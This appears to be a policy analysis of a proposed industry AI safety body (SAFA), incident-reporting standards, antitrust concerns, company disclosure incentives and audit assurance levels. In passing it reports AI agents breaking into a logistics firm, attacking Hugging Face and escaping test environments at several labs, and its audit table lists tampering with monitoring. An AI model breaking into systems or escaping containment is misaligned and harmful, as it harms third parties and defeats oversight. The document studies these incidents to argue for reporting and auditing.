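SAFA has modeled itself on FINRA but so far lacks the features that make FINRA effective. If one developer reported that its agent had broken into a logistics firm and another kept quiet about a similar break-in, SAFA might be able to do no more than expel the silent one, which would cause that developer some embarrassment. If the developer were one of the three founders, expelling it could deprive SAFA of a large part of its funding and most of its claim to speak for the industry.

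A body that only writes reporting rules could work without the power to punish, as the IASB does. The lack of oversight is a bigger problem, because a government asked to put someone else's rules into its law will want to know who could have objected while the companies were writing them.

### Rules written by the companies they bind

Companies that write their own reporting rules can leave out what they would rather not report. For example, they could require a report only after an agent has harmed someone, which would exclude every near miss. Stan notes that Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI. On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert group's recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, set the baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Even Dario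 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a public agency with the power to block unsafe models, so SAFA may not be his first choice.

The companies' best reply is that they know the most about their own systems, and that legislators have already borrowed heavily from documents developers wrote. A board with an independent majority could use that knowledge and still outvote the companies. Hassabis proposed such a majority, but none of the reports on SAFA mentions one. The definition of "independent" would also matter, because a looser rule than the IASB's might count a professor as independent even if the founders gave her laboratory free computing power.

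A simpler doubt is whether the industry needs another organisation, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already founded the Frontier Model Forum, which works on frontier safety and standards. 李 reports that a person who took part in the Forum's work says companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body, which may not solve the problem. SAFA would add something if its incident rules required reports that California's law does not, such as one on a break-in where nobody was hurt.

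### Smaller companies and open models

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails. His complaint, quoted by The Straits Times, is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Hassabis's proposal answers part of this. It exempts models below the frontier, such as those from start-ups and universities, and gives open-source developers a place on the board. It also moves the threshold as models improve, which is better than fixing it. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold covers only the leading companies when a legislature passes it but catches much smaller ones a few years later.

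However, the leading companies at SAFA could in effect set the threshold at which a rival must start paying for audits. They could also exclude others unintentionally by writing rules that suit their own way of doing business. The three founders run their best models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse. A company that lets people download its model often cannot see how they use it, and users can remove the model's safeguards. If SAFA required usage logs in incident reports, an open-model developer might have none to submit. A fairer rule would require any evidence the developer has and let it explain what it cannot see.

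### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and a standards body is largely a group of competitors making agreements. In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. He replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that it could look like "moat digging", according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His concern is much the same as Gomez's.

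Whether SAFA needs an antitrust waiver probably depends on what it does. If three companies agree to report incidents within 72 hours on the same form, their customers lose nothing. But if they agree to delay their next models by six months, they are restricting what they sell, which antitrust law exists partly to prevent. Hassabis's proposal includes both kinds of activity, since the body he proposes could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers became serious enough. A body that wrote only reporting rules would face much less antitrust risk.

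The plan would still carry some antitrust risk. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, had packed a standards association's meeting with people who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The court held that the makers could be liable under antitrust law even though they had not broken the association's rules. A reporting standard that only closed models could meet might lead to a similar claim, so open membership and public drafts would protect SAFA's founders as well as their competitors.

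Developers that share safety information directly with one another risk breaking antitrust law. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, suggests that a governance body could reduce this risk, because he thinks developers need a third party to pass the information on. SAFA could do this for incident reports, provided its staff did not also work for the founders.

### Meta's opposition

Meta objects to coordination itself, and would presumably still object if SAFA were open to everyone. Zuckerberg argues that AI laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. According to ETV Bharat, Meta believes that neither a private nor a public body should govern AI safety, and that each company should be responsible for its own products.

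A company does have good reason to avoid accidents that drive away its customers. It has less reason to worry about harm to outsiders, and Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Recent experience also counts against the argument. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta itself had all confirmed by the end of September that AI agents had escaped from their test environments, according to Fladgate. If the existing incentives were strong enough, that should have been rarer. (Huang takes a harder line than Zuckerberg on one point. He opposes new AI regulation, but says that a laboratory that cannot contain its experiments should shut down.)

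Meta's absence would weaken SAFA whether or not Meta's argument is right. The public could not compare Meta's incidents with those of the other large developers, and a founding member that considered a rule too expensive could point to a major competitor that did not have to follow it. But Meta has signed the White House accord, so it will accept some shared commitments. It might be easier to persuade Meta to use SAFA's incident form than to join SAFA.

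### Several private bodies instead of one

Ball's 2025 paper proposes an alternative to a single body, in which the government would license and supervise several private organisations. A developer could choose to have any one of them certify that it met a higher standard of care than the law normally requires. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified developer's chatbot to cheat pensioners out of their savings, the pensioners could still sue the criminal but would have trouble suing the developer.

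The private organisations would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows which approach works best, so he wants to try several at once. He would also regulate the company rather than the model. Regulating the company fits incident reporting better than Hassabis's review before release does, because it covers models that a company uses only internally.

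The usual danger of letting companies choose their regulator is that they choose the most lenient one. Ball recognises this and includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". To make these safeguards work, the supervising government would need some of the technical knowledge that the scheme is supposed to get from the private sector.

Competition has a more basic drawback for reporting. If one organisation defined an incident as any unauthorised access and another required proof of harm, a break-in with no proven harm would appear in one developer's report but not in another's. Readers would again be comparing documents that do not match. Competition makes much more sense for checking the reports. In accounting, companies in many countries use one set of standards but choose among competing audit firms. AI could work the same way, with a single body defining the terms and several licensed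 organisations checking developers' reports.

California has already moved towards the licensing half of Ball's idea. In 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and another law that sets up a state registry of AI auditors. If SAFA writes its own qualifications for auditors, it will have to make them compatible with the state's.

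The legal protection Ball proposes as a reward for joining also has limits. It covers misuse by customers, but the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents that acted without anyone's instruction, so a developer worried about those would gain little. The protection would also matter less to a developer whose main legal risk was a fine from the European Commission, because it would come from American law.

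### What would make SAFA international

Hassabis hoped that an American body would be a starting point for shared international standards. FINRA is an awkward model for that, because its power comes from American law and an American agency supervises it. If SAFA put itself under a US agency to answer its critics at home, the US government would trust it more, but China and the EU would find it harder to accept. An international SAFA would need an oversight board drawn from several countries, like the IASB's Monitoring Board, even if that meant giving up the chance of having FINRA's powers.

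Its leadership would have to change as well. Three of the four people reported as candidates for its most senior posts, Sriram Krishnan, Arati Prabhakar and Condoleezza Rice, have served in US administrations. According to 李, the companies had not yet contacted some of those on the list. The IASB reserves most of its seats by region, and its predecessor had founders from several countries. SAFA could begin by giving non-American developers such as Cohere and France's Mistral a vote on its first drafts. Asking them to comment on finished rules would do little to answer Gomez.

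At least one private American body has become more international before. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, worked under a US government contract from its early days until 2016, and other governments complained about this for years. When the contract ended, ICANN kept its private board and its headquarters, and governments continued to advise it through a committee. But the internet already depended on the system ICANN ran, so countries had a strong reason to stay. Countries could ignore SAFA without consequence until developers or large markets adopted its rules.

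Some of the countries and companies SAFA would need are already making commitments elsewhere. Canada, France and four other countries have signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The signatories agreed to disclose the risks of frontier models and develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere's signature suggests Gomez will accept common standards if he has a say in them. Google, Meta, the United States and China have not signed. SAFA's three founders would therefore look more credible abroad if they all made the same promises there.

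Australia may be harder to persuade. Its planned law would let requirements change as global standards develop, according to Piper Alderman, so it could accommodate an international reporting standard. But after the Medicare portal incident, the government would probably want SAFA's rules to set a deadline for warning a country whose systems an agent has entered.

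## Why developers would accept a common reporting standard

A common standard could save developers money once enough regulators accepted it, and many would probably use it for that reason alone. Getting them to report candidly would be harder. A company can fill in a shared form with vague answers, and judging by earlier voluntary promises, many probably would.

### When one report costs less than several

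Suppose a developer operates in three jurisdictions, each of which requires its own safety report. Each report takes 10 weeks of staff time, so the developer spends 30 weeks in total. An international body then publishes a standard. A report that meets it takes 14 weeks to prepare, because it has to satisfy more readers, and another 2 weeks to file in each jurisdiction that accepts it. Any jurisdiction that doesn't accept it still requires its own report, which takes 10 weeks.

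In general, let n be the number of jurisdictions, c the cost of a separate report, F the cost of the common report, s the cost of each filing and k the number of jurisdictions that accept it. Separate reports cost cn in total. The common route costs

F + sk + c(n − k)

Each acceptance saves the developer c − s, which is 8 here. The common report cost the developer F, or 14, so the common route is cheaper only if the number of acceptances, k, is greater than F/(c − s), or 1.75.

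| Jurisdictions that accept the common report | Cost of the common route | Cost of separate reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 30 |
| 1 | 36 | 30 |
| 2 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 |

If only one regulator accepts the common report, developers have no financial reason to write it, and that regulator may conclude that nobody wants the standard. A standard-setter would therefore do better to bring in two regulators together than to persuade them one at a time.

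This result depends on how much each jurisdiction changes the standard. If each added its own requirements and filing cost 6 instead of 2, the developer would gain only if at least four jurisdictions accepted the report, and it operates in only three. A common core with a long list of local additions could easily cost more than the separate reports it replaced.

The example also assumes that a developer writes each separate report from scratch, which is unrealistic for California, New York and Illinois. If the first state report cost 10 and each near-copy cost 3, all three would cost 16, while using the common report would cost 20 even if every state accepted it. Most of the savings would have to come from regimes that differ more, such as California's and the EU's, and OpenAI already gets some of those savings by writing one framework for both. But part of the common report's cost of 14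 is probably a start-up cost. If the report cost only 7 from its second year, it would save money from then on even if only one regulator accepted it.

### Why a shared template does not make developers candid

This arithmetic doesn't depend on how much the developer reveals. Suppose developers A and B use the same template, which asks about weaknesses they found in testing. Each can answer candidly or disclose as little as the template allows. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

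| | B is candid | B discloses little |
|---|---|---|
| A is candid | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A discloses little | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If two AI developers, A and B, both report candidly on safety, customers and regulators can compare them fairly and have more reason to trust them. If only A is candid, A's failures make the news and B looks safer than it is.

Developer A is better off disclosing little whatever developer B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B is candid, and 2 instead of 1 if B isn't. B faces the same choice, so both disclose little and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were candid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

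A template with fields for specific details would help a little, but a developer that had never run a test could still truthfully leave that field blank.

Developers might stay candid because they report repeatedly. Suppose each of two developers is candid until the other withholds something, then stops being candid for good. A developer that withholds first gains 1 that year and loses 1 in every later year. It does better by staying candid if it values each year's payoff at more than half of the previous year's. But this requires each developer to notice when the other withholds something, and outsiders can't easily spot a test result that a company never published.

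Outside pressure could also change a developer's choice. Disclosing little is better by 1 in both columns, so a developer would do better to report candidly if candour brought an extra reward of more than 1, or if withholding brought an expected penalty of more than 1. If an auditor caught one evasive report in four, the penalty for each one caught would have to be more than 4.

### Who signed the EU's Code

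The EU's Code of Practice is the closest thing to a test of whether developers will accept detailed reporting rules they did not write. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign it in August 2025. In September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) showed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's page gives no reason for the lower number.

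Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Mistral are among the full signatories. The length of the list overstates how many companies accepted demanding safety duties, because the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Many of the other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are far from the frontier.

The Commission promises signatories of the EU code of practice less administrative work and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved their compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Because companies benefit from signing, we can infer fairly little from a signature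 about how candid a company will be afterwards.

Meta, which later also opposed SAFA, refused to sign any of the Code, claiming that it restricted innovation. Meta therefore lacks the legal certainty that signatories get, a disadvantage that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) also noted. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". The chapters it didn't sign cover transparency and copyright, so a developer that would reject a broader reporting standard might accept one limited to safety.

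### What happened to earlier promises

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each.

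The companies met 53% of the criteria on average. OpenAI did best with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, often because the promises were vague. It is hard to decide, for example, whether a company has kept a promise to "advance privacy".

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Eleven companies published no evidence that they were keeping their promise to protect model weights. (Wang and colleagues put the average score on weight security at 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. With eleven zeros and no full marks, only the lower figure is possible.)

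A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company could guard its weights well and have good reasons to keep the details private. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed what the companies did. But the White House set up no way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to publish an account of what they have done, perhaps six months later.

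The promise companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 was easier to check, because signatories agreed to publish a safety framework and anyone can see whether a company has published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers, seven of which had signed. By June 2026, five of the seven had published a framework, while Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had not.

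Companies that kept this promise could still weaken their frameworks later. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is much the same reasoning as in the payoff table, because a company that holds back alone is worse off while its rivals gain.

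### How much developers disclose

For the same index, seven independent experts graded the nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a company survey, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. An A was worth 4 points.

| Developer | EU Code | Seoul promise of a framework | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Kept | C+ (2.66) | B+ |
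| OpenAI | Signed | Kept | C (2.28) | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Kept | C (2.01) | B- |
| Meta | Refused | Kept | D+ (1.32) | D+ |
| Z.ai | No public position | Not kept | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | D |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Kept | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Did not sign | F (0.47) | D- |
| Mistral | Signed | Not kept | F (0.33) | D- |

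Whether a company signs commitments is a weak guide to the rest of its conduct. Mistral signed everything but ranked last, below Meta, which refused to sign the Code and ranked fourth.

The grades depend on how much weight the experts chose to give each indicator and on company statements that the institute could not verify. The institute also campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Its information-sharing grade takes into account whether a company answered its survey and endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. One survey answer is useful regardless of the grades: OpenAI indicated that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, although California law already obliged it to report some incidents.

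*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, ranging from training data to how people use the finished model. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place, each scoring 14.

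The fall in the average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers also made the test harder, keeping only nine of the old indicators unchanged and adding 55 new ones. Participation is a clearer measure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that filled in the researchers' form fell from 74% (14 companies) in 2024 to 30% (seven companies) a year later. The 14 companies in 2024 released new information on about 17 indicators on average, so a shared template can lead companies to publish facts they had not disclosed before.

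Of the companies that declined, one said it was too busy and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. A third said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell to businesses.

Much of the index has little to do with safety. The average score on its five risk indicators was 32%. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 60%, Google and Meta 20%, and Alibaba, Mistral and xAI 0%. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. That matters for a safety report, since a model may do well on a test simply because the questions were in its training data.

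Wan and colleagues scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, and all five finished in the middle of the ranking. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. If so, publishing a ranking slightly penalises the most secretive companies and does little to reward the others for being open.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Thirteen of the largest 100 companies develop general-purpose models. Eleven of these acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only two acknowledged misalignment.

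The sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which are not listed on a stock exchange, so it provides no evidence about the companies a frontier standard would affect most. A company can also acknowledge a risk and do nothing about it. The study is more useful for deciding what a reporting form should cover. If the form listed misalignment, a company with nothing to say about it would have to leave a visible gap. Saeri and colleagues propose a short common core of risks for all large companies, with additions that depend on the company's industry and its role in AI. They invited 173 of the companies to correct the record, and 16 replied.

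### What could make candour pay

Access to a large market is probably the strongest reason for a developer to file a report, but it may not make the report more candid. Suppose access to the EU is worth 5 to a developer and any completed form secures it. Both of the developer's choices in the payoff table then gain 5, and disclosing little is still better by 1. Access would affect candour only if the regulator rejected evasive reports, which would require staff who could recognise them.

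Business customers may have some influence on how much developers disclose. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more open than the rest. But four companies are too few to prove much, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company prioritises transparency. A bank that buys a model may also care more about where the training data came from than whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

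Investor pressure has a similar limitation. Saeri and colleagues found that companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their industry vulnerable to it. Among the 100 largest companies, each extra point on a five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the likelihood of acknowledging the risk. Companies seem somewhat more willing to discuss dangers to themselves than dangers to everyone else. Investors could encourage a developer to report fraud or a stolen model, but they would probably do less to encourage reporting on dangers to the public. And a developer with no publicly traded shares doesn't have to write an annual report for stock-market investors.

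Insurers could reward candour directly by giving a discount to developers that share their test results. If the discount were worth 1.5, a candid developer would get 4.5 or 2.5, depending on what its rival did, compared with 4 or 2 for disclosing little, so it would choose candour whatever its rival did. An insurer could also keep the results confidential, which would remove much of the embarrassment. This is only a possibility, since none of these studies measured what insurers do.

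Developers already share some sensitive information when they can do so privately. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum announced in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not name the companies or describe the incidents. A company that privately warns a rival about a shared weakness helps both of them and avoids publicity about its own failure. Companies would probably answer a reporting standard's questions more candidly where they could do so confidentially, but the public would then have to trust whoever read the answers.

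Legal liability could make developers more or less willing to disclose their models' failures. The institute notes that families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. A company may worry that a frank report on its model's failures will help other families sue. But if a court later obtains the company's internal test results, having hidden them could make its legal position much worse. Lawsuits are more likely to encourage candour if the law bars some uses of honest reports in court and penalises concealment heavily.

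### Chinese developers and companies elsewhere

Chinese developers are mostly absent from the voluntary arrangements. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments. Neither company has published a safety framework or taken a public position on the EU Code, and nor has Z.ai. The SemiAnalysis review found safety results for very few of the models that Chinese companies release.

Chinese companies do not always rank at the bottom, though. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26 in the transparency index, below average but ahead of Mistral and xAI. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, while xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. Z.ai's chief executive also signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. But Wan and colleagues got no reply when they approached the company under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Two other Chinese companies, Baidu and 01.AI, declined to take part.

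Public documents may also understate how much Chinese companies report. Chinese rules require them to remove unlawful AI-generated content and to report both that content and misuse by users to the authorities. Outsiders can't see those reports or judge how candid they are. The institute concluded that the companies' grades mostly reflect the rules they work under rather than their own safety efforts, and it criticised them for deferring entirely to the government.

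The cost example suggests that the Chinese government's decision would matter more to Chinese developers than any foreign regulator's. Suppose a Chinese developer has to report only in China and the EU, at a cost of 10 each. Its total costs would rise from 20 to 26 if only the EU accepted the common report, but fall to 18 if China accepted it too. Under these assumptions, a developer that reports only in China would never save money, because saving requires more than one jurisdiction to accept the report.

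Very little is known about companies in most other countries. Neither index scored a developer from India, Japan, South Korea or the Gulf states. Canada's Cohere signed the EU Code but declined to take part in the transparency index. The most encouraging case is AI21 Labs, a much smaller Israeli company. Its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, the third highest. It gained 19 of those points after it clarified or added to its answers in response to the researchers' first assessment.

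## How a standard gains legal force and how reports are checked

To reject an evasive safety report, a regulator needs a standard with legal force in its jurisdiction and someone who can tell an evasive report from a candid one. Governments have several established ways to turn an outside standard into law, but much less experience checking AI safety reports. Research on accounting suggests that checking reports matters more than giving the standard legal force.

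### Endorsing a standard or naming it in a law

Endorsement is the most deliberate route. When the IASB issues an accounting standard, a European advisory group studies it and advises the Commission. The standard has to be compatible with a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the European public good and produce accounts that investors can understand, rely on and compare. A committee of member states votes, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. The Commission publishes the text as EU law only after that. The EU can refuse a standard or leave part of it out, as it did with the hedging rules, but endorsement takes time. The IASB issued its standard on insurance contracts in May 2017 and revised it before the EU endorsed it in November 2021.

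A legislature can avoid this review by naming the standard in a law, but it then has to decide which edition applies. Suppose a law requires developers to follow a global reporting standard that gives them ten days to report an incident, and the standard-setter later cuts this to three. If the law names the first edition, the deadline stays at ten days until the legislature amends the law. If the law names the standard "as amended", the deadline falls to three days without a vote by elected officials. When American federal agencies incorporate a published standard into a regulation, they can adopt only a specific edition, not later ones. For AI, a legislature might do best to keep the definitions fixed until it amends them, but let the lists of tests change with the standard.

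Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer's framework only has to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The bill does not name any standard, and a developer could probably comply by explaining that it had looked at existing standards and adopted none.

Developers have to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that writes a standard into its framework is bound by it. If the standard requires notice within three days of any break-in by the developer's AI agents, and the developer takes ten, it has broken its framework and faces a fine, even if the act's own definition of an incident would not have required a report. Adopting a standard is voluntary, though, and the developer can withdraw the commitment later by publishing a new version of the framework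 with a justification.

### When one rule counts as another

An equivalence clause lets a company satisfy one rule by following another. SB 53 has such a clause for federal incident-reporting rules that California's Office of Emergency Services may designate. A developer declares that it will follow a designated rule, and the state treats it as compliant for as long as it does. A developer that breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. If the federal rule becomes too lax, the office must revoke the designation.

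California can't designate an international standard under this clause. But the clause covers federal guidance as well as federal law, so a federal agency could publish guidance based on an international standard, and California could then accept that guidance without a vote in Congress.

In the text from the Illinois General Assembly, a developer can satisfy the whole act, not just the part on incidents, by following a designated federal rule, but that rule must also require independent audits. A common international standard with no audit requirement would therefore be of little use in Illinois, even if a federal agency adopted it in full.

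The EU has a different arrangement, called a presumption of conformity. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, they write it, and the Commission checks it and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. They can still challenge the company, but they bear the burden of proof. A company may use its own method instead, but it must then show that it complies.

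The AI Act also allows harmonised standards to give a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, although JTC 21's current work covers high-risk uses. Until such a standard exists for these models, developers can rely on the Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the Code does not give them the presumption. A good harmonised standard on model reports would therefore give companies more certainty than they can get now.

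Only a European standard can become a harmonised one. CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt a global body's text first, as they often do with ISO's. (A body that hoped to live on selling its documents should also know that the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards in 2024.)

### Trade law

Trade law binds governments rather than companies. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim. Peru invoked this article against the EU, which had reserved the name "sardines" for a species caught mainly around Europe. An international food standard let sellers of other species use the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines".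 Peru won in 2002, and the EU later changed its regulation.

The agreement would be of limited use to an AI standard-setter because it covers goods and excludes services. A household robot with a model inside it is a good, but access to the same model over the internet looks much more like a service, and frontier developers mostly sell access. Even for the robot, a duty to report a break-in might not count as a technical regulation, because the agreement concerns a product's characteristics and how a company makes it. The WTO's agreement on services also mentions international standards, but it only requires that the international standards a member applies be taken into account when judging whether that member's rules are too burdensome.

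In a dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2012 that a standards body qualifies as international only if it is open to all WTO members, and that a body countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. SAFA, as its three founders have planned it so far, would not qualify either. The Appellate Body has also had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved. Article 2.4 therefore does little more than give another reason to governments that already want to use a common standard.

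### Certifying countries instead of companies

All of these routes leave each government to decide whether to enforce the standard after adopting it. To address this, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a treaty organisation, which GovAI has promoted, to certify jurisdictions. Its inspectors would check whether a country's laws and regulators met an agreed minimum, and the country would keep supervising its own companies.

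The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee air safety rather than inspecting every airline. Trager and colleagues would add trade restrictions as a stronger incentive. Participating countries would refuse to import goods that use AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to sell that jurisdiction the specialised chips needed to train models. Companies that stood to lose customers and chips would press their own government to meet the standard.

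Foreign inspectors would examine a regulator's powers and records, so they would not necessarily need to see a company's model weights. This is an advantage for rivals such as the United States and China. The organisation would also need far fewer AI engineers than one that tested every model itself.

However, certification is only as reliable as the inspectors' ability to detect a regulator that has good rules but never enforces them. The United States would be hard to certify at present, since it has state laws on frontier AI but no federal one. An organisation could perhaps threaten sanctions against a small country whose firms build on other developers' models, but refusing to certify the United States would cut its other members off from most of the best models, so they would be tempted to certify it anyway.

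For reporting, the proposal is largely compatible with a private standard-setter. Someone would still have to write the minimum requirements that countries must enforce, and a treaty organisation could use the private body's text.

### What happened when countries adopted accounting standards

Accounting provides the best evidence on what a common standard achieves without better enforcement. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) examines what happened to share trading when countries made the IASB's standards compulsory.

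They looked at liquidity, meaning how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. One common measure is the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. If a dealer sells a share at £10.10 and buys it at £9.90, the gap is 20p. Dealers widen the gap when they suspect that other traders know more about the company than they do, so better accounts should narrow it.

Earlier research had found that liquidity improved around the time of the switch in standards, but some countries had also strengthened their enforcement at about the same time. Germany, for example, set up a panel in 2005 that chose companies' accounts for review without waiting for a complaint. Either change could have improved liquidity, so Christensen, Hail and Leuz separated the two by comparing companies that had experienced both, only one or neither.

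| | Enforcement improved substantially | Enforcement did not |
|---|---|---|
| Company switched to the IASB's standards | Liquidity improved | Little evidence of a gain |
| Company did not switch at that time | Liquidity improved by a similar amount | Used for comparison |

Across all the countries, compulsory adoption had little effect on liquidity. The gains were concentrated in Britain, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which had made substantive changes to enforcement. Other countries saw little benefit, even those that already had strong legal systems. The bottom row shows that companies that faced tougher enforcement without changing their standards did about as well as those that experienced both changes.

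The study does not prove that enforcement caused the gains. Governments chose when to strengthen it, and something else that happened in those five countries may have helped. Christensen, Hail and Leuz acknowledge this. Liquidity is also an indirect measure of whether accounts are honest, and markets can be wrong. (Germany's panel failed to uncover the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, and the government ended its role after 2021.)

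Companies, like countries, differ in how seriously they adopt a standard. In *Adopting a Label*, Daske, Hail and colleagues (2013) sorted companies that took up the international standards into "serious" and "label" adopters, based on how each company's incentives to be open, actual reporting and outside scrutiny changed around the switch. When companies adopted the standards voluntarily, liquidity and the cost of raising money often did not change on average. Only the serious adopters saw more liquidity and could raise money more cheaply. The results were similar when adoption was compulsory.

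A company that becomes more open may also be changing in other ways, perhaps because it is about to expand abroad, so the standard may deserve only some of the credit. But the pattern is much the same as with the Seoul promise on AI. Google DeepMind and xAI both kept that promise, and readers could learn very little from this about the rest of their conduct. A global AI template is unlikely to do better if no one checks the answers.

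The problem is harder for AI. Investors could at least partly tell the two kinds of company apart, and the serious ones benefited, but no share price shows readers of a safety report whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### How much an auditor has to see

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described what outside checking might involve and proposed four AI Assurance Levels. They started from a distinction in financial audit, where accountants can give "limited" assurance, which roughly means that they found nothing wrong in a fairly light review, or "reasonable" assurance, which requires much more evidence. Readers who don't know which one they are getting may trust a report too much.

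| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Versions of one system from the outside, with some safeguards on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems, samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
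| 3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, including the models' internals and training data | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a floor for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 1 was already possible in January 2026, and they expected level 2 to be possible by mid-year with some investment. They call level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible for now, and give 2027 as an optimistic date for both. The cost estimates are loose, but a $1 million audit would cost a large developer no more than California's maximum fine for one violation.

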